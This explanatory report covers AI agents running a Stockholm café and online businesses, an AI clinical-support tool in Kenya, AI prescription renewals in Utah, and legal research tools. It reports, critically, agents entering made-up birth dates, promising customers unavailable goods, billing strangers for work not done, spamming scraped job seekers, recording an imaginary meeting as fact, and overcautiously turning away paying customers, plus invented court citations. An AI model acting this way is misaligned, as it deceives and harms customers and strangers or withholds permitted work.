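Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge and people making the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers.

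Mona did worse at daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones that kept spoiling. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

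Early reports drew opposite conclusions about the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks. Three days before it appeared, Landymore wrote that the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. It was too early to tell which was right, because a new café attracts curious visitors and has to pay for equipment and supplies that it won't need to buy again.

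The later figures are worse. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue, before counting rent, wages or coffee. Revenue in the first month averaged roughly $200 a day, so unless the average sale is now above $20, the café takes in less than it did in the spring. Better ordering would reduce waste but wouldn't bring in more customers.

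### Remembering orders, rules and promises

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of its limited context window. This would explain the gloves and napkins. It doesn't explain the eggs, which Mona ordered for a café with no stove, apparently without checking the order against the equipment.

*What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary by the human-resources firm Employment Practices Solutions, says that the employee handbook had "disappeared" from the agent Luna's working memory. The attendance policy was still in storage, and Luna could find it as soon as someone told it to search, but for months nothing prompted it to. A larger context window would only delay this kind of failure, because a shop that stays open long enough will fill any window.

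Claudius's imaginary meeting with the security team is more troubling in one respect, because it went into the agent's notes. An agent that later reads such an entry has no obvious way to tell it from a record of a real event.

Ordinary software could handle much of this. An ordering system can show current stock and recent orders before it accepts a new order, just as Claudius's inventory system showed what each item had cost. A time clock can count late arrivals and send the manager the relevant rule after the third. For payments and deliveries, the agent can check the bank's and supplier's records instead of its own notes. These systems supply the information when the agent needs to make a decision, so the agent doesn't have to notice that something is missing.

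### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

Project Vend, the store and the café are single cases, each with its own model and staff. Andon Labs ran a more systematic test, MMM-Bench, in which three current models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. Each had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to sell to them.

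All 15 lost money. These averages follow from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* and the revenue that Faisal gives:

| Model | Average loss | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 | $282 |

Astra had the smallest losses because it did the least. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising and asked people for help 21 times, partly because it refused to accept the terms of websites the businesses needed. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A business that spent nothing would have done better than all 15, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at running a company.

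Fable found real customers. Its two businesses with the highest sales sold energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316) and funeral programmes printed at short notice ($338). The funeral business lost $503, more than any other in the test and about half of Fable's total loss. Fable's other four businesses lost an average of about $128. With only five businesses per model and such varied results, the gap between Fable and Neon could easily be due to chance.

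The main problem was the cost of finding customers. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% would take around 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales. At the same average price, those sales would have brought in about $1,640, against total spending of about $1,710. On that rough estimate, Fable would have nearly broken even, before any extra cost of delivering the additional orders.

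All 15 businesses lost money, but the test lasted only 77 hours, so this is weak evidence of whether the agents could have made a profit in six months. Few new companies make a profit in their first three days, and advertisers normally need time to learn which adverts work. The test also ran in the weeks before Christmas, an unusual period that may have helped some of these businesses and hurt others. It was too short to show the kind of memory failures that Luna and Mona had.

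The agents' conduct is more informative than the profit ranking, because a false statement on the first day is a problem however long the business lasts. Neon completed tasks that the other agents referred to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Some of Astra's caution would also be useful in an ordinary company, where an employee should check before accepting a contract. The profit ranking doesn't count Fable's refusal or Astra's caution in their favor.

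Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Both are earlier models than those in MMM-Bench. Managing simulated stock and suppliers well evidently doesn't mean that an agent can persuade real strangers to buy.

A similar test by another company suggests that the rules matter as well. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting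 strangers may have prevented similar behavior, but the two tests used different models, so comparing them can't show how much difference the ban made.

Bottleneck Labs also counted the cost of running the models. Its agents used about $2,800 of computing ($400 per business) and spent only $360 on everything else. The losses in MMM-Bench, which average $183 per business, exclude computing. If computing cost about as much per business there, the true losses were roughly three times the published figure.

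## Medical care: checking clinicians in Kenya and renewing prescriptions in Utah

A mistake in a clinic can leave a patient with the wrong drug, and two medical projects handle this risk in opposite ways. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model checks clinicians' work and never treats patients. In the US state of Utah, software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a prescription and doctors check its decisions, though the plan is for them to check fewer over time. Researchers have tested the Kenyan tool in a large randomised trial, while the main published result from Utah is how often doctors agree with the software.

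### How AI Consult works

Penda's 16 clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, and who often have no specialist to ask. They type their notes into an electronic medical record, and Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

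- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or leave it.
- Red means a possible safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

AI Consult only gives advice. It can't order a test or prescribe a drug, and a clinician who has acknowledged a red alert can carry on without changing anything.

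Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, assumed that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, in 2024, which they did in only about 60% of visits. For the second version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Penda had to make red alerts rarer because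 clinicians start to ignore a tool that constantly interrupts them.

### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. (The two groups in their paper add up to 39,579, probably because of two swapped digits.) They then had 108 doctors rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the results for March and April, after a first month in which clinicians got used to it:

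| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The percentages are relative to the error rate without the tool. Together with the last column, they imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. This is a useful improvement, but clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of visits, by the doctors' standard.

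The doctors rated written records, not the visits. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examines a child's ears but doesn't record it will look worse than one who examines them and does. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors also agreed only slightly better than chance on which records contained an error, though random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

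The tool also took up clinicians' time. The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Ignored alerts, before and after coaching

At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert in any category was still red. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool, because the software also ran during their visits without showing them the alerts. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference.

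Penda's managers read the alerts and found that most were good. They then started a campaign to get clinicians to use them:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching.
- Training sessions went through real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care.
- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and saw how it compared with their colleagues' rates. Many were surprised by the result.
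- Coaches asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

| | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, without it | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
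| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors are small enough that they could be due to chance. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so the later gains must have come mainly from what Penda changed around the model. They can't all be credited to coaching, because during the first month Penda also rewrote some prompts and fixed a fault that had slowed the tool when many clinicians used it at once.

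Coaching did not work for every clinician. By the end, the most responsive tenth left no visits in red, but the least responsive tenth were getting worse again.

Two patients died after AI Consult raised red alerts about their care. The first was a baby who came in during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them, because at that point the pop-ups did not always appear and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. The second was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool while the silent version was raising red alerts. Penda's reviewers thought that both deaths might have been preventable if someone had seen the alerts and acted on them.

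Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%, while among clinicians without the tool it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the alerts. They may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger them.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in Nature Medicine, tested whether the improvement in records extended to patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors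 then decided which patients had experienced a treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis or dying.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimated odds of failure were therefore 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

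The number of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but that decrease appears only after the adjustment.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Clinic populations differ, and some clinics will have more treatment failures whatever tools their staff use. If the AI group had more patients at those clinics, its overall failure rate could be higher even if the tool helped at every clinic.

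An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because it is used mostly at the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis largely avoids this distortion by accounting for each clinic's usual failure rate.

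Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal themselves. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation but is weaker support than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The analysis also adjusts for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with unusually many failures could have contributed to the reversal.

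The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the clinics were so unevenly represented. But the adjustment changes the direction of the result, and chance could explain both the adjusted and unadjusted figures, so they are weak evidence of a benefit.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The trial did find better records. The panel graded 2,000 of them, and the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 70% higher with the tool. There are several reasons why this might not reduce treatment failures within two weeks:

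- Many patients recover anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up even after a poor diagnosis.
- Some benefits take longer to appear. Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a crisis within 14 days, and a missed heart defect might not either.
- A good plan may not change what happens next. Patients still have to afford the medicine, take it and come back if they get worse.
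- The notes may improve more than the care. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and this could raise its rating without changing the treatment.

The trial's more specific measures support this last concern. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, and they did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often. These comparisons involve too few patients to rule out an improvement, but they depend less on how well someone writes.

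Patients' own reports can mislead in a different way, since a patient who wanted an antibiotic and got one may be satisfied even if it was unnecessary. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

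### Statistical power, coaching and an older model

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that advises on all kinds of illness. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's rate was exactly the 2% they had planned for. The trial was too small because they had assumed such a large effect.

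The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms from the tool. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it, and reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them.

Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so any clinicians who moved from the tool to the control group may have kept good habits learned from it. The researchers added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, although the 2025 results had improved only after Penda started pushing clinicians to follow it.

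GPT-4o was an old model when the results came out in June 2026, and newer ones would probably give better advice. Penda had also needed a model that answered within seconds, because clinicians won't wait longer. But a better model would not make clinicians read alerts they were ignoring. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) argues that model performance is no longer the limiting factor.

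The model costs four cents per patient to run, so even a small benefit would justify the expense. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it leaves out the full cost of owning the system. Longer visits, like those in the 2025 study, would also add to the cost, but the typical visit in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups.

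### Wrong advice and false reassurance

Clinicians can trust a tool too little or too much. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 232 cases in which clinicians ignored the advice, clinicians followed some or all of it in the other 484. The panel's main objection was therefore probably that clinicians had followed good advice only partly.

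But 42 of the 1,000 alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who obeyed every red alert would follow bad advice about one time in 24. Penda's coaching could make this worse, because clinicians can improve their left-in-red rate by clearing any alert, even a wrong one. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. The easiest way to improve the rate in that case would be to prescribe pills instead.

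A green tick can also mislead. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour in each visit with the doctors' ratings, including visits where the clinician could not see the colour:

| Last colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours are informative. But a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error, and for the choice of tests the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinician who takes green to mean "this has been checked" is making much the same mistake as a lawyer who doesn't look up the cases a model cites.

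Neither study shows how far clinicians would follow wrong advice. To measure that, researchers would have to deliberately give wrong advice to a randomly chosen group of clinicians, which they could do with written cases but not with real patients. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that clinicians who rely on such a tool for years could lose skills. The fall in first alerts during the 2025 study suggests the opposite, but that study lasted only 11 weeks.

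### How Doctronic renews a prescription

In Utah the software does the work and a person checks it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. It reached an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

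1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
4. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
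5. The software either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that an approved renewal came from an AI system.

The list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control. Some need more care, such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The software can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic also left all injections off the list.

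The software must also escalate a case if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. But if the software can't read the label, the agreement gives the patient only an email address for technical support.

### Reducing the doctors' role in stages

The agreement reduces the amount of review as more patients use the service:

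| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes through. In the second, a doctor can still find every mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug. In the third, doctors will never see most of the renewals.

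Starting this way is sensible because the state can stop before the riskier phases. However, the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, without setting a minimum standard for the results. There are also too few patients to rule out rare harm. If none of 250 patients had a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3/250, at 95% confidence). If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases had one, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%.

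Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (August 2026) says that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

### Results so far

The pilot was still in phase one in August. Fierce Healthcare reports the state's figures for the first five months, which work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

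- The software recommended 72 for renewal. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the other 6.
- A second doctor looked at those 6 and thought that about 4 were fine. That leaves about 2 renewals that neither doctor supported.
- The software did not approve the other 28. Doctors agreed with about 19 of these decisions and called about 9 overly cautious.

In the published results, the first doctor agreed with the software 91% of the time, and at least one of the two doctors agreed 97% of the time. The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about an important symptom, the doctor might not know it was missing. The state has since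 started an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can adjust the software to approve more requests. This would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily. It would also make the existing agreement rates less useful, because they describe a more cautious version of the software.

Neither the state nor the company has published data on patients' health, such as whether they took their medicine more regularly, had side effects or ended up in hospital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office had no robust evidence of benefits. It rates the disagreements between doctors and software as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. It also mentions an outside security test that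 found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to trick the system.

The evidence before the launch was also limited. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the state based its decision partly on a company analysis of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2%. According to Doctronic's proposal, the software's main diagnosis matched the doctors' in only 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

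### Who is responsible for a mistake

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Under the agreement, the state won't take action against Doctronic for letting its unlicensed software renew prescriptions. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the doctor relied on the software and had no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies involved.

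It isn't clear how such a lawsuit would go. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software, so there may at least be money to compensate an injured patient.

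Federal law is another open question, because Utah can suspend only its own rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to check each time whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

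The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the normal standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address what happens when doctors stop reviewing every renewal. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also expressed concern and called for strong safeguards.

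Both sides have a point about renewals. The board describes what a careful doctor should do, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, software that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. It could also help people who would otherwise run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

The biggest disadvantage of Doctronic's software may be that it lacks information about the patient. AI Consult reads the clinic's own notes, but Doctronic's original procedure relies on a photograph, the Surescripts records and the patient's answers. A patient may not remember that a blood test last month showed a kidney problem. In May the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the board, says that changes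 to the pilot include improved requirements for records and continuity of care, and the removal of one drug from the list.

The agreement doesn't include a comparison group, so even if all three phases go well, they won't show whether patients do better or worse than those who renew through their own doctor. To find out, the state would have to follow similar patients who use the ordinary process and compare the two groups' missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

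## Legal research and invented citations in court

Legal research should be easier to check than a diagnosis, because lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions that anyone with access to a legal database can look up. But by October 2026, courts had dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that an AI model had made up. Some of the filings came from large firms with written rules for checking AI output.

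### How a legal research tool answers a question

A general chatbot without a search tool answers legal questions from what it learned in training, and it may produce a plausible citation to a source that doesn't exist. Commercial research tools first retrieve passages from cases and laws that resemble the question, and the model then writes an answer with links to them.

Filings that reach a court can still contain citations to invented cases or wrong descriptions of real ones.

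The best-known example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the links lead to real documents, but a tool can still misdescribe a real case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report that Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had decided. They also asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real case by another judge, probably because one of the parties was named Luther.

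Such mistakes are easy to make because, besides the court's conclusion, a decision sets out the losing side's arguments, earlier rulings and rules that the court is about to overturn, any of which may match the question closely. *Robers* is easy to find in a database, so only someone who reads it will discover the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support their answers.

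### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption.

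The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer failed if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main claims. A grader who had not seen the original grades checked 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or wrongly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
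| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, the answer was false or wrongly sourced almost half the time (17 / 37), compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI (17 / 82). The two tools look equally safe in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer. All three tools still made fewer errors than GPT-4 working without a database.

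Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. A single false statement was enough to fail an answer, so length probably explains part of the difference. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that, as a safeguard, the software removed citations to overturned cases after the model had written the answer. If so, readers still saw the false statement but lost the link they could have used to discover the error.

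The error rates don't measure how often lawyers got bad answers in ordinary use, because about 60% of the questions targeted known difficulties. They are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, which both came out in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the error rate for tools of this kind.

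### Newer tests

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported much better results in *VLAIR* (2025). The test put 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT's answers were as accurate as the specialist tools' (80%), but it scored six points lower on average for its sources.

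These scores combine accuracy, sources and presentation, so they don't show how often a tool misdescribed a case. Companies could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published results, which include neither Westlaw nor Lexis, may therefore make legal AI look better than it is.

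*Benchmarking Legal RAG*, by Afane, Hariri and colleagues at Stanford (2026), tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while starting a business. The two big companies did badly, with Westlaw's survey tool scoring 58% and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

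The tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis's missed 71% of those laws. Its answers also depended on how the question was asked, which a lawyer who asked only once would not have noticed. On 24 questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers selected three states at a time instead of all fifty, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

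The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they found that many of its apparent errors were correct answers that government lawyers had missed. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers, but only 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw's tool were correct, so a full recheck would probably raise that tool's score by only a few points. Westlaw's tool also had less context to work with because it accepted only 300 characters per question.

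General chatbots haven't steadily improved at citing real cases either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The test ended with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's current models.

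### A trial with law students

These tests measure what a tool writes, but a lawyer can correct a bad answer before using it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to see how AI affects the finished work. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the researchers gave 127 law students six tasks, including an email to a client, a contract, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that searches a legal database.

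Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 had not done in earlier research. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but contained some invented material. Work done with Vincent contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

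This is encouraging for retrieval, but Vincent and o1-preview differ in other ways besides database access, so we can't conclude from the trial that retrieval made the difference. Students in an experiment may also check their work more carefully or less expertly than a lawyer with a deadline. In a later trial with about 100 students, reported in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and using it early did not weaken students' understanding of the law.

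### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court*, and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI. The list grew by about five cases a day between May and October. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), also from October, cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

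Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before filing. It probably also undercounts misdescriptions of real cases, since these are harder to spot than invented ones.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the list can't show how often AI use leads to an error. The number of listed cases grew about elevenfold in the year to May 2026, but if AI-assisted filings grew as fast, the error rate did not change. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for such errors, which may explain some of the growth. The list shows that courts have a growing problem, but not that lawyers are becoming more careless or the tools less accurate.

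### A firm that had a checking policy

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court. It represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company at the centre of an alleged fraud. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge in a letter, which describes the checks the firm had in place:

| Check | What happened |
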